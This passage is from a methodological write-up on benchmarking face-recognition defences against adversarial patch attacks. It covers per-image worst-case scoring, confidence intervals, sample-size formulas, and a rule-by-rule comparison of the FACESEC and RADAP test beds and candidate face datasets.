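Even the worst-shape score can be too high, because it is calculated with the same shape on every photograph. Suppose a defence is tested on ten photographs. It fails on photographs 1 to 3 with glasses, 4 to 6 with stickers and 7 to 9 with a respirator, and never fails on photograph 10. Its accuracy is 70% for each shape, so its worst-shape score is also 70%. But an attacker who chooses the best shape for each photograph succeeds on nine of the ten, so accuracy falls to 10%.

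Writing $r_{ik}$ for the result on photograph *i* with shape *k*, and *K* for the number of shapes, the three scores always have this order:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\min_k r_{ik}\ \le\ \min_k\frac1n\sum_i r_{ik}\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_k\frac1n\sum_i r_{ik}$$

The left side is the per-image worst-case score, the middle is the worst-shape score and the right side is the average score. The first two are equal only if every photograph that fails under any shape also fails under the worst shape.

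RADAP's published percentages are enough to bound the per-image score but not to calculate it. For SAC under the ordinary attack, the score lies between 0% and 21.83%. For RADAP without grid filling, the five failure rates add up to 57.63%. Even if every failure fell on a different photograph, 42.37% of the photographs would survive all five shapes, so the score lies between 42.37% and 78.86%.

The true figure for RADAP is probably in the upper part of that range, because RADAP misidentifies 6.00% of clean faces and an attacker who leaves the colours unchanged can repeat those errors with any shape. If those same faces fail under all five shapes, the lower limit rises to 66.37%.

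A real attacker cannot change accessories between video frames, but he can choose the one that works best with his own face. A benchmark could therefore also find the most damaging shape for each person, across all of that person's photographs, and score the defence against it. This score lies between the per-image and worst-shape scores, provided each person has the same number of test photographs.

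For random families, testers should also state how many regions the attacker may try. An attacker can generate many blobs and keep the most damaging, whereas a test with one blob per photograph measures only the average blob's effect. If each blob had an independent 78.86% chance of failing, ten blobs would all fail on only about 9% of photographs. Results for the same face are not independent, so the real drop from 78.86% would be smaller.

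### How many photographs a test needs

A measured rate would change if the tester drew another sample of photographs. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent photographs, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In FACESEC, face mask attacks on the FaceNet model trained with DOA succeeded for 24 of 100 photographs. The formula gives a margin of 8.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 16% to 32%. The success rates on the other four recognisers were above 70%, far outside this interval, so chance does not explain the difference.

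The formula fails at 0% and 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. If an attack fails on all 100 photographs, its true success rate could still be about 3%. Several of FACESEC's rates are exactly 0% or 100%, but these do not prove that an attack never works or always works.

Separating two defences takes more photographs than measuring one. Suppose their true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a difference of *d*, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If each defence has its own set of photographs, the number needed for each is about

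$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{d^2}$$

Distinguishing a defence with 90% accuracy from one with 85% requires about 680 photographs per defence. Distinguishing 55% from 50% requires about 1,560. With only 100 photographs per defence, two defences near 50% would have to differ by about 20 points to be distinguished.

Using the same photographs for both defences usually reduces the number, because only the photographs on which they disagree carry information about the difference. If *q* is the share on which exactly one defence is right, the number needed is about

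$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(q-d^2)}{d^2}$$

For a difference of five points, this gives about 310 photographs if the defences disagree on 10% of them and 930 if they disagree on 30%. A test set of 1,600 would be enough in either case, and also if the defences were tested on separate sets of photographs.

These formulas treat photographs as independent, but several photographs of one person tend to succeed or fail together. If there are *m* photographs of each person and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent photographs is

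$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

RADAP's test set has roughly 7,000 photographs of 100 people, or about 70 each. If we assume a correlation of just 0.05 between results for the same person, these photographs give only as much information as about 1,570 independent ones. The margin of error for an accuracy near 91% would then double from 0.7 to 1.4 points. FACESEC avoids this problem by using one photograph per person, but its test is much smaller.

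Testers should also train each defence several times from different random starts and report the spread of results, because a large set of photographs cannot show how much a result depends on the particular training run.

### How FACESEC and RADAP compare with these rules

| Rule | FACESEC (2021) | RADAP (2023 preprint, 2025 journal version) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole shape families | Yes for glasses and face masks; stickers are rectangles in several pieces | Yes for four families; no for random blobs |
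| Change one property at a time | No | Partly: charts vary the settings within each family |
| Compare training and test families | One training family, evasion only | Two training families for evasion, one for impersonation |
| Tune without the held-out shapes | Not stated | Not stated for the grid size |
| Use the same recogniser and occlusion training | Same five architectures; only one defence | Not in the main comparison; yes for SAC in a separate test |
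| Report the true-region ceiling | No | Yes, for MobileFaceNet |
| Report robust accuracy and target success | Target success only without a defence | Robust accuracy for both goals; no target success rate |
| Count impersonations as evasions | No | No |
| Run an adaptive attack for every shape | Yes for evasion, because DOA is the recogniser itself | Evasion on one recogniser; the attack may not have targeted the grid |
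| Report the per-image worst case | No | No |
| Use enough photographs to separate defences five points apart | No, 100 | Probably, roughly 7,000 |

RADAP follows more of the rules than FACESEC, partly because Liu and colleagues set out to compare defences on new shapes. FACESEC mainly tested recognisers, and DOA was a small part of it. But FACESEC's evasion test of DOA is easier to interpret than RADAP's adaptive test of grid filling, because DOA has no separate step that an attack could fail to account for.

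If either group saved the names its recognisers returned, it could calculate the per-image worst case and count impersonations as evasions without running new attacks.

### Which faces to use

Each test bed uses 100 people from VGGFace2, but the papers do not list their names, so another group could not rebuild either set from its paper alone. RADAP was published in 2025 but may have used an older copy of VGGFace2, so it does not show that new researchers can still download the dataset. Testers should confirm access and permitted uses before they build a benchmark on it.

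The 2025 challenge used CelebA and LFW, and its organisers say they are releasing their dataset and attack software. This makes it the most recent public starting point, but most of its attacks are not patches, and it tests open-set recognition.

LFW is a poor source for a closed-set test because it has only about 2.3 photographs per person (13,233 photographs of 5,749 people), while FACESEC used 150 training photographs per person. CelebA is more promising, with over 200,000 photographs, but testers would first need to check how many people have enough for training, tuning and testing.

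Whichever collection they choose, testers can publish the list of image files, the training and test split, every patch region and the attack code. Another group with access to the same photographs could then repeat the test exactly. If the collection later disappeared, the group could still use the same regions and code on other faces, but the scores would not be directly comparable.
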